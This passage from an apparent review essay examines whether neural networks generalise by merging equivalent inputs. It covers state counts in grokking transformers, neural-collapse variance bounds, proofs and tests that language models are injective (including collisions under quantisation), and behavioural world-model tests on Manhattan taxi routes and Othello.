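Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging more directly by counting states in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96. They held out 60 per cent of the pairs and counted the distinct attention patterns and distinct hidden vectors every 250 passes. The number of attention patterns rose and then fell, much as the number of states did in their recurrent parity network, but the hidden vectors showed no clear merging. When they repeated the experiment with addition, where generalisation was more sudden, the attention patterns again split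 and merged, while the number of distinct hidden vectors kept increasing.

Merging helped the recurrent network generalise to strings longer than any in its training set, but a transformer that processes two numbers in a single pass never receives longer inputs.

The evidence about attention comes only from one-layer networks on two closely related tasks, and van Rossem and Saxe did not test whether preventing the attention patterns from merging would prevent generalisation. They also examined two of the intermediate quantities used to compute attention, and found some merging in the values but none in the keys.

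The state counts also depend heavily on the tolerance. Van Rossem and Saxe treated two vectors as one state if they were closer than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two vectors at the start of training. With a much larger or smaller tolerance, they counted either a single state or the maximum possible number throughout training.

The counts also don't show which pairs shared an attention pattern. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, attention patterns did not correspond to the answers. By their formula for one of the heads, the share of attention that goes to the first number is about 0.64 for (1, 3), 0.50 for (2, 2) and 0.60 for (4, 0), although all three pairs sum to 4. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) all get about 0.50 in every head, although their sums are 2, 4 and 6. Sharing an attention pattern does no harm here, because the vectors that each head copies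 still differ. If van Rossem and Saxe's addition network works similarly, some of the merging they found may join pairs that need different answers.

### A late fall in variance

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, propose that networks generalise late because the vectors within each class draw together late. The quantity that matters in their account is the spread of a class over the whole population of possible inputs, including those outside the training set. They rescale the vectors so that the longest has length 1. Let $v_c$ be the average squared distance of the inputs in class $c$ from their mean, and let $m_{ck}$ be the distance from that mean to the boundary with class $k$, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. Then

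$$\Pr(\text{error on class } c) \;\le\; \sum_{k\neq c}\frac{v_c}{v_c+m_{ck}^2}.$$

With two classes and a mean 0.5 from the boundary, the bound is 50 per cent for a variance of 0.25 and about 4 per cent for a variance of 0.01. With 113 classes, the bound is the sum of 112 such terms, so the variance has to be far smaller for the bound to guarantee anything.

The bound shows that a small variance is sufficient for accuracy if the means are far enough from the boundaries, but not that it is necessary. It counts spread in every direction, although only spread across a boundary can cause an error. The same argument works if, for each competing class, $v_c$ is replaced by the variance perpendicular to the boundary with that class. This version can guarantee high accuracy even when equivalent inputs are widely scattered in directions that don't affect the output, as they are in the neuron activations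 of Nanda and colleagues' network.

To explain the delay, Sakamoto and Sato prove that a network's training loss becomes small within a time of order $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and that the variance on its training examples becomes small within a time of order $1/(\lambda\eta)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the second time is about a hundred times the first, ignoring constants. However, both times are upper bounds. The variance could fall earlier, so the theorem allows a delay but doesn't prove that one will occur.

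The slower process is a balancing of the last two weight matrices. Weight decay gradually brings the network towards

$$W_L^\top W_L = W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top .$$

Suppose that the output layer $W_L$ ignores a direction $v$, so that $W_L v = 0$. At exact balance,

$$\|W_{L-1}^\top v\|^2 = \|W_L v\|^2 = 0,$$

so the previous layer puts nothing into that direction. Images with the same label have nearly the same output once the network fits its training set, and balance then makes their last hidden vectors nearly the same too. This would seem to rule out the unread differences in Nanda and colleagues' neurons, but the theorem assumes that the last hidden vectors come straight from a linear step, whereas those neurons apply ReLU.

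Sakamoto and Sato also show that the variance in the training examples gets closer to the variance in the population as the number of training examples per class grows. How close it gets also depends on the size of the weights. This can't guarantee accuracy in general, because Zhu and colleagues' networks also merged images that had been given random labels.

Their main experiment trained a four-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits. Its initial weights were eight times the usual size, to delay generalisation. The variance on the training examples fell when test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted its training set, and stronger weight decay made both happen earlier. A convolutional network, whose design suits images, showed no delay, and its variance fell as it fitted the training digits. These results fit the account, but weight decay changes much else in a network, so they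 don't establish that the falling variance caused the improvement.

### Does this conflict with the hidden vectors?

Sakamoto and Sato did not test their account on modular arithmetic. They exclude it because its answers are ordered numbers, which they say makes the task closer to predicting a quantity than to choosing a category. That reason seems debatable, since Nanda and colleagues trained their transformers to choose among 113 separate answers. Because of the exclusion, Sakamoto and Sato's account does not directly contradict van Rossem and Saxe's result.

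The two measurements could also disagree on the same network. Suppose the vectors for equivalent pairs are 10 apart, and two vectors count as one state if they are less than 0.1 apart. If training brings the vectors to 1 apart, their variance falls by 99 per cent, but the number of states doesn't change because the vectors are still too far apart to count as one.

Transformers pose a separate problem for the simplest form of the variance account. Sakamoto and Sato trained a one-layer transformer on handwritten digits. It did not generalise late, and its rescaled variance did not track test accuracy, but the ratio of spread within classes to spread between them fell as accuracy rose. They conclude that the separation between class means also matters, which is consistent with their bound.

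*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* presents a stronger challenge, using delayed generalisation to separate the possible causes in time. Neural collapse and flatness both appeared near the point where networks began to generalise. Networks pushed towards collapse did no better than networks kept from it, but networks kept away from flat solutions generalised late, even with designs and datasets that don't normally show a delay. The paper also proves that collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions. Because these experiments intervene on collapse, they are better evidence about its role than Sakamoto and Sato's matching curves. They leave open the narrower possibility that networks generalise when the spread across class boundaries becomes small enough.

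### A circle in place of a simplex

In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) also questioned whether the classes in modular addition form the simplex that neural collapse predicts. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to add modulo 97. A simplex for 97 classes needs 96 dimensions, but the network's output weights and embeddings each formed a circle in a plane. Their analysis suggests that the circle has the lower total loss when weight decay is strong enough, because its saving in weight penalty grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the simplex's slight advantage in cross-entropy stays bounded.

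Tan and colleagues explain the delay by the order in which the layers organise themselves. The output weights settle into a plane first, and the embeddings follow. If the columns of $W$ are the weights for each class, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a hidden vector $h$ is proportional to

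$$W(p-y).$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden vector is a combination of the class weights, so the loss directly pushes hidden vectors only within the plane of those weights. Any shrinking of differences perpendicular to the plane has to come from weight decay. This is a reason to expect equivalent inputs to merge first, or only, in the directions that the output layer uses.

Tan and colleagues' theorems about the circle assume that all inputs with the same sum already share a vector aligned with the weights for that sum, so they don't show that these inputs have to merge exactly. A weaker condition is enough for correct answers. If the output weights are 97 equally long vectors, evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring answers are about 3.7 degrees apart. The network then answers a pair correctly whenever the pair's vector in the plane has positive length and points within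 about 1.9 degrees of the correct answer's vector.

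## Language models that give every prompt its own state

In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, equivalent pairs of numbers kept different hidden vectors, although the differences barely affected the output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a large class of language models, with probability one, no two prompts share exactly the same vector. If this holds for models in use, they generalise without ever giving two prompts exactly the same vector.

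The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, which read a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. It is about the last-token state, the vector that the final layer computes at the prompt's last token and that the model uses to make its prediction. A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output.

### Why collisions have probability zero

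The result is surprising because the parts of a transformer readily turn different vectors into the same one. LayerNorm, for instance, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out identical. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and this step merges two of them only if their vectors happen to differ by the same amount in every entry. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly states that transformers are not strictly invertible but can be when their inputs are restricted.

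Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$. Let $\theta$ be the list of all the model's weights and $r(s;\theta)$ the last-token state for $s$. The prompts collide when

$$g(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues first show that $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that a power series gives its exact value near every point. Such a function can't be zero throughout a small region unless it is zero everywhere. If it is not zero everywhere, its zeros have measure zero, like a curve in a plane, which has length but no area. Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and gives one prompt the state $ab$ and another the state $a^2$. The states are equal when $a(b-a)=0$, which describes two lines in the plane of possible weights. A point chosen at random from the plane lands on one of them with probability zero.

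To show that $g$ is not zero everywhere, we only need one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off every layer, so that the state is just the last token's embedding, and give those tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ in length, we can give their last positions different position vectors. If they differ only at an earlier token, one attention head can copy information about that token to the last position. With random starting weights, any given pair therefore has probability zero of sharing a state. Since there are finitely many pairs, the probability that any of them shares a state is also zero.

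Training might still undo this. With the loss $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 1, a single step of gradient descent takes every starting value of $\theta$ to exactly 0, and the random start no longer offers any protection. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out this kind of squashing for step sizes between 0 and 1. A step is the map

$$\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ the cross-entropy loss. It can flatten a region of weights only where the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is zero. That determinant is itself analytic, and it isn't zero when all the weights are zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. After the step, the weights still have probability zero of lying in the collision set. The same is true after any finite number of steps, whichever training examples each step uses.

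### Where the guarantee ends

Some of the conditions are mild. The vectors need at least four dimensions, each layer needs an attention head, and the activation function must be analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 language models and found that all use analytic activations, such as GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. They also note that prompts collide if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, and can collide if the model rounds its numbers or uses an activation with a kink.

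The conditions on training are harder to meet. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and to other smooth optimisers, but leaves out clipped gradients and low-precision updates, both common in practice. On a real computer the weights can take only finitely many values, so the argument from measure zero doesn't strictly apply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions the same caveat. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) assumes that GPT-2, an early language model, meets all the conditions. That assumption is reasonable for the model's design but not for the arithmetic of its training.

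The proof also relies on a learned vector for each position in the prompt. In many current models, position affects only the attention weights. Suppose such a model reads the string 1 or the string 11, one token per symbol, with no marker at the start. Every position then holds the same vector, so attention returns the same average regardless of its weights. The two strings therefore have the same last-token state in every layer, whatever the model's learned weights. Since 1 has an odd number of ones and 11 an even number, this model can't solve parity. Von Strauss's version of the theorem covers such cases by stating that, in each layer, either the weight settings that produce collisions have measure zero or no setting makes the model injective. A marker at the start of every prompt, which many models use, removes the collision between 1 and 11.

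### Searching trained models for collisions

The proof doesn't fully cover real models, so tests on trained models matter more. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, then compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion in all. They tested GPT-2 and Gemma 3 in several sizes, along with Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories. They counted two states as a collision if they were within $10^{-6}$ of each other, and found no collisions in any layer. Even in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold.

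They then ran a more targeted search, taking the ten prompts whose states were closest together, adding every vocabulary token in turn to each, and comparing the resulting states. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, this meant comparing more than 343 billion pairs, and again they found no collisions.

The distances usually grew with depth. In Phi-4-mini, the closest pair was 0.014 apart in the first layer, 1.3 in the middle layer and 9.0 in the last. The vectors also get longer with depth, so larger distances don't necessarily mean that later layers push prompts apart. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length in each layer, the results stayed roughly constant across the layers of the Llama 3 and Qwen models he examined.

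He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and measured the distance from each prompt's state to its nearest neighbour. For 99 per cent of prompts, that distance was more than about a fifth of the average vector length, and it showed no steady change during training. So training did not move these prompts' states closer together, as it did for strings in the parity network. However, the prompts were ordinary pieces of text that need different continuations, so a network that merged only equivalent inputs would also have kept them apart.

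### Collisions from rounding

Engineers often save memory by rounding a model's numbers, a practice called quantisation. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. They report that the rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between states, although their figures for 4-bit weights show increases of only 79 per cent for Llama and 54 per cent for Mistral. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose states can still differ by small amounts, whereas rounding the states can make two of them identical.

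von Strauss tested this with models of up to 8 billion parameters and prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts. He found no identical states in what he calls full precision, which here means 16 bits per number, and none after rounding the states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers.

Von Strauss's rounding step depends on the largest entry in a layer, ignoring sign. If that entry is 30, the step is about 0.24 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits, so at 4 bits every entry between −2 and 2 becomes zero. One unusually large entry can therefore erase differences in all the others. He points out that other ways of choosing the step could reduce this distortion, so the number of collisions depends on the rounding scheme as well as the model.

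He also derives a condition under which rounding is safe. With a step of $\delta$, rounding moves each entry by at most $\delta/2$, and so moves a vector of $d$ entries by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. If the closest two states are $m$ apart, they can't meet as long as each moves less than $m/2$, which gives

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per state, so the step must be smaller than $m/64$. Von Strauss reports that this fits his results, since the condition holds at 8 bits and fails at 4 bits in the deeper layers, where the collisions appear. The fit is only suggestive, because the condition is sufficient to prevent collisions but not necessary. He also took $m$ from a plot of the distance that 1 per cent of prompts fall below, not from the closest pair.

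Some collisions are unavoidable even without deliberate rounding because, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, a transformer works with a finite number of bits. At 16 bits per entry, the last-token state of Llama 3.1 8B can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are possible states. It accepts prompts much longer than that, so some prompts must share a state. Most of these would be meaningless strings of tokens, and a search through a few billion pairs of ordinary texts could easily miss every collision.

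### Why exact merging can still happen elsewhere

The theorem covers any finite number of training steps, whereas the exact merging in van Rossem and Saxe's two-string model and in neural collapse happens only in the limit of training. Both descriptions are correct, because a gap between representations can stay positive at every step and still approach zero, as it would if it halved every thousand steps.

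ReLU allows different inputs to merge within finite time. Suppose a single unit computes $\text{ReLU}(wx+b)$ for the inputs 1 and 2. If $w=-1$ and $b=0$, both outputs are exactly zero, and they stay zero after any small change to $w$ and $b$, so the weights that cause a collision fill a region of the possible weights. If $w$ and $b$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, both outputs are zero about 45 per cent of the time. With GELU, the outputs for $w=-1$ and $b=0$ are about −0.16 and −0.05, and they would be equal only if $w$ and $b$ happened to satisfy an exact relation.

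A layer with many ReLU units merges two inputs only if every unit gives them exactly the same output, which is much less likely than a single unit doing so. Each transformer layer also adds its input to its output, so a difference between two inputs can bypass units that would erase it. Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network has ReLU units but no such bypass.

The tests also use different standards for when two vectors count as the same. If the hidden vectors' standard deviation is 1, a gap of 0.005 counts as a merger under van Rossem and Saxe's one-per-cent rule for the parity network, but is 5,000 times Nikolaou and colleagues' collision threshold. The choice of standard can change the result even within one model. In von Strauss's results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at full precision, some pairs of prompts in the early layers count as merged with a tolerance of 0.01, but essentially none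 do with a tolerance below 0.0001.

### Prompts that need the same next word

The theorem gives another reason to reject the strict claim that generalisation requires identical representations. But it is weak evidence about how models generalise, because it applies equally to an untrained model with random weights. The property it establishes therefore can't explain what models gain from training.

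Equivalent prompts are also rare for a language model, because a user can always continue with "repeat my last message word for word". The task therefore requires the model to keep almost all prompts distinct, although a transformer can also do this through the vectors at earlier positions.

Prompts can still be equivalent for the narrower task of predicting one token, and Nikolaou and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, they took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same instruction to complete a sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". In the other, they gave models short lists of translations or sums and changed only the separator, writing "House ->" in one prompt and "House :" in another. These are the smallest distances between states in Llama 3.1 8B:

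| Prompts compared | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary texts | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Different passages, same fox sentence | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| Same translations, different separators | 0.694 | 1.632 | 4.202 |
| Same sums, different separators | 0.789 | 2.126 | 8.245 |

The fox prompts show that a model can predict the same word from thousands of states that are all at least 6.2 apart in its last layer. The larger values in the lower rows don't mean that the model pushes prompts with the same answer apart, because a larger sample tends to contain closer pairs, and the first row is a minimum over five billion pairs while the separator tests have only about 140,000.

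Someone who thinks that merging matters could reasonably reply that most of this distance may have no effect on the prediction. The output layer might be almost insensitive to the directions in which the states differ, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The fox states would then have merged in every direction that matters to the prediction. Alternatively, the differences might affect the scores, but too little to change the answer. If "dog" scores 12 and the next best word 7, shifting each score by up to 2 can't change which word comes first. The distances alone don't distinguish these explanations. That would require moving one state part of the way towards another and measuring how the scores change. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes the relationship between the recoverable information in a state and the directions used for prediction as an open question.

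*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different next-token probabilities too. In exact arithmetic, then, a typical transformer gives two different prompts different states, and its output layer does not completely ignore the difference. For these models, it is more useful to ask how strongly a difference between two states affects the output than whether the difference is zero.

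Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless conclude from injectivity that learning can't consist purely of discarding information layer by layer. In GPT-2 Small, they added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts and estimated how many dimensions the resulting states occupied. The estimate fell from about 21 in the first layer to 16 in the last, while the average smallest distance between states rose from 1.9 to 4.6. Some of that rise may again come from longer vectors. Still, the states occupied fewer dimensions without any of them merging, so a network can simplify its representations while keeping every input distinct. This distinctness also creates a privacy risk, since anyone who obtains a model's hidden states may be able to reconstruct the user's prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues did this without error for 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small, using the states at every position.

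If a language model merged any inputs, one would most expect it to merge paraphrases and translations. "The shop is shut" and "The store is closed" must have different states if the theorem applies, but the theorem sets no minimum distance between them. In their collision tests, Nikolaou and colleagues inspected the closest pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral and found nearly identical pieces of code, typically with an extra blank line or two at the end of one. They saw no differently worded prompts that were comparably close. But a random sample of web pages and code probably contains few paraphrases, so their absence from the closest pairs is weak evidence of how far apart paraphrases usually are.

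A direct test would compare, at each layer, a sentence's distance from its paraphrase with its distance from an unrelated sentence. All three sentences would have to end in the same token, because the last token has a large effect of its own. In the first layer of Llama, prompts with the same translations but different separators were never closer than 0.69, while prompts with unrelated openings and the same final sentence came within 0.05 of each other. A translation will usually end in a different token from the original, so comparing last-token states could overstate the difference in meaning between the two sentences.

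## Street directions: different routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test equivalence by a network's behaviour rather than by distances between its hidden vectors. They give a network two histories that lead to the same situation and check whether it allows the same continuations after both. In their main example, transformers learn to give street directions in Manhattan, and two routes to the same corner are equivalent if the trips have the same final destination. One transformer failed the test for about half of the situations but still handled most detours.

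### Same state, same continuations

The test rests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite automata. Let $L$ be the set of legal sequences of moves. As in the parity task, two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent if they agree after every continuation $x$:

$$s_1x \in L \iff s_2x \in L .$$

By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise $L$ exactly when this relation divides all histories into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton has one state per class, so two histories reach the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

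That continuation can be long, so checking only the next move may miss it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns. A move is illegal only if the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Although a model that makes no errors about which next moves are legal must have recovered the automaton, one that makes very few errors may be far from recovering it.

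### Two tests on a map with four corners

Take a square block with two-way streets along its west, south and east sides, and no street along the north.

| Corner | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| North-west | S |
| South-west | N, E |
| South-east | N, W |
| North-east | S |

From the south-west corner, the routes "N, S" and "E, W" both return to the start, so the same continuations are legal after either one. The compression test samples continuations that the model accepts after the first route and checks whether it also accepts them after the second. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 0.01. If the model accepts "E, N, S" after the first route but rejects the final S after the second, the pair of routes scores 0, even though the model accepts the first two moves after both. A pair scores 1 only if the test finds no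 such difference, and compression precision is the average score.

The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. The route N ends at the north-west corner and the route E, N at the north-east corner. S is the only legal move from either, but S, E is legal only from the north-west. The true boundary $B$ is the set of continuations that are legal after the first history, illegal after the second, and legal after both until their last move. Among continuations of up to four moves, it contains S, E and S, N, S, E. The model has a boundary $B_m$ of its own, defined by what it accepts, and the two scores are

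$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{members of } B \text{ that the model accepts after } s_1 \text{ only}}{\text{members of } B},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{members of } B_m \text{ that are legal after } s_1 \text{ only}}{\text{members of } B_m}.$$

If the model's boundary contains the legal sequence S, E and the illegal sequence S, N, E, its precision is 1/2. Its recall is also 1/2, because it misses the legal sequence S, N, S, E.

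A model that merges the two northern corners has a recall of 0 for this pair. It can still propose a legal move every time by alternating S and N, so a test of its next moves would not reveal the over-merging.

### Manhattan

The full map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each move is one of eight compass directions. A state pairs the current intersection with the destination, giving about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route. The first is the shortest path between the endpoints of a real taxi ride. The second is the shortest path between such endpoints after random delays are added to the streets, and the third follows randomly chosen streets for up to 100 moves.

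| Training routes | Legal next moves | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for legal next moves are rounded, and no model was perfect. When Vafa and colleagues limited the compression test to a single further move, the random-walk model scored 1.00. Its score fell to 0.50 only when they compared whole continuations, as one would expect from the Myhill-Nerode argument.

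The shortest-path model's low recall results partly from its training task. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would reject most of the continuations in the true boundary. The training task is a weaker explanation for the model's poor compression score, because the shortest way from a corner to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the corner.

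Random walks probably helped because they include many different continuations from each state. In van Rossem and Saxe's model of two strings, equivalent strings were also more likely to merge when they shared more continuations. The amount of training is a less likely explanation, because the noisy-path model processed more data in total, with five passes over 1.7 billion tokens against the random-walk model's one pass over 4.7 billion. Both models have 1.5 billion parameters.

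### A strict score and an adjustable threshold

The compression test samples 30 continuations for each pair, and a single disagreement reduces the pair's score to 0. If continuations passed independently, half the pairs would fail even if each continuation had a 97.7 per cent chance of passing. But they are probably not independent, because raising the number of samples from 10 to 30 lowered the shortest-path model's score only from 0.14 to 0.10. This suggests that some pairs fail on many continuations while others rarely fail. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports the fraction of continuations accepted after both histories, so its scores on the Manhattan routes aren't comparable with these.

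The threshold matters even more. If the model gives a turn a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other, the pair fails. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02, it passes. The test therefore detects differences only where they cross the threshold, unlike the definition of causal states, which requires equal probabilities. For the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues report these scores from a smaller run:

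| Threshold $\epsilon$ | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the model accepts almost anything after any history, so equivalent histories look alike and so do different ones. Both scores are therefore necessary. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of their models coherent, which is correct by their standard. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk model comes much closer to passing both tests than one would expect from the usual score of 0.50.

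### Detours

To test whether these failures matter in use, Vafa and colleagues had each model give directions but replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. Random detours used any legal move, while adversarial detours used the legal move the model ranked lowest. The table shows the share of valid rides.

| Model and type of detour | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
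|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The random-walk model failed the compression test for about half of the states, but it still completed 97 per cent of its rides when every second move was replaced at random. These results are compatible because the two tests depend on different moves. The model fails the compression test if its predictions after two routes to the same corner disagree about even a turn with a probability of 1 per cent. When it gives directions, it always chooses its most probable move, which can be legal after both routes even if the less probable moves differ.

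Vafa and colleagues take the detour results as support for their metrics, since the model with the best scores also handles detours best. But three models are too few to show which score matters. The random-walk model is also far better at distinction than the other two, and only its training included aimless turns.

Later experiments on random-walk routes suggest that compression isn't the main factor in handling detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with several objectives and replaced 75 per cent of the models' moves with random detours. Ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of 0.65 and 85 per cent valid rides. An objective that predicts several future tokens, called JTP, halved the compression score to 0.32, but 87 per cent of rides were valid. Another multi-token objective left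 compression at 0.64 and raised valid rides to 95 per cent. So among these models, treating equivalent histories less consistently did not make the models worse at handling detours.

### Why the random-walk model fails

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they randomly corrupted correct routes to match the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's picture of the city is incoherent.

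Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden vectors of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the vectors from many visits. On new rides, the nearest average at one layer identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7 per cent of the time. But the network could have held this information without using it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), for instance, finds that board positions decoded from chess models seem mostly independent of the moves those models generate. Beckmann and colleagues therefore changed the encoded position to another intersection and checked whether the model then chose the right move from there. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials.

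They then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed it. In every pair, the vectors at the end of both routes identified the correct shared corner. The failures came later, during the continuations. To show this, they kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination.

| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuations | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
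|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

Longer continuations offer more chances to disagree, but length can't be the whole explanation, since the continuations in the last three rows are almost equally long. Distance matters because rides in the training data were rarely still far from their destination after going on for a long time. When a ride is in that situation, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and signals for other intersections can then lead to illegal moves. The 4,516 intersection directions that Beckmann and colleagues measured lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap.

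These findings change the explanation for the failure, but the model still fails. A model whose predictions depended only on the current intersection and destination would make the same predictions after both routes, so it would pass the compression test however many mistakes it made. When a pair of routes fails the test, some difference between them must therefore still affect the output. That difference need not be in the last vector, because a transformer also reads earlier positions. On rides of about 30 moves, removing the location signal from all the earlier positions reduced correct identification of the current intersection from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent.

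Beckmann and colleagues also made the model more consistent without bringing equivalent histories closer together. After each move, they added the average vector for the correct intersection at one layer. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success under adversarial detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Two routes that have reached the same corner receive the same added vector, so the distance between their vectors at that layer doesn't change. The addition makes the useful signal stronger relative to the rest of the vector.

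A smaller random-walk model had the same compression score as the large one, 0.52, but succeeded on 78 per cent of adversarial detours, compared with 63 per cent for the large model. Beckmann and colleagues found that the smaller model lost track of its position about a third as often.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Training data made an even larger difference in Othello, a board game in which different openings can lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers that both predicted legal moves well. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves at random, the first model completed 5 per cent of its games legally and the second 97 per cent. The model with poor compression was therefore also the more fragile of the two, but it was much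 worse at distinction as well.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* tested eight language models available in 2024 on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. Its compression test gave each model two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, then asked whether a further statement was consistent with the clues. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. According to the paper's text, no model exceeded 40 per cent, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They also depend on the models' written reasoning and answers, so they don't isolate how the models represent the clues.

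### Testing equivalence by retraining

Agreement on continuations is one sign that a network treats two histories as equivalent. Another is that what it learns about one carries over to the other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an "inductive bias probe". They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled histories, and check its predictions on other histories. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalises by state should give two histories in the same state the same label each time, and its labels for histories in different states shouldn't agree more often than chance. Each of these properties is scored separately, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative.

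In one task, an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions, or stays where it is. All the pretrained networks proposed only legal moves, but a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The LSTM may have scored higher because passing all information through a single running state encourages a network to treat equivalent histories alike, but the architectures differ in other ways too. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting board positions and an untrained one scored 0.71, so pretraining did not help.

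A network can predict well on the original task without scoring well on the probe. Giving equivalent inputs the same vector helps when labelled examples are few, as in Dubois and colleagues' theorem. Fine-tuning during the probe can also change the network's representations, so a low score doesn't show that the original vectors were far apart. The scores do seem to matter for learning new tasks, since networks that did better on the Othello probe also transferred better to tasks such as judging which player had more pieces.

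Vafa and colleagues found that when these networks confused different states, those states tended to have the same legal next moves. In Othello, a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got it wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Similarly, the model on the four-corner map merges the two northern corners, which allow the same next move but different later moves.

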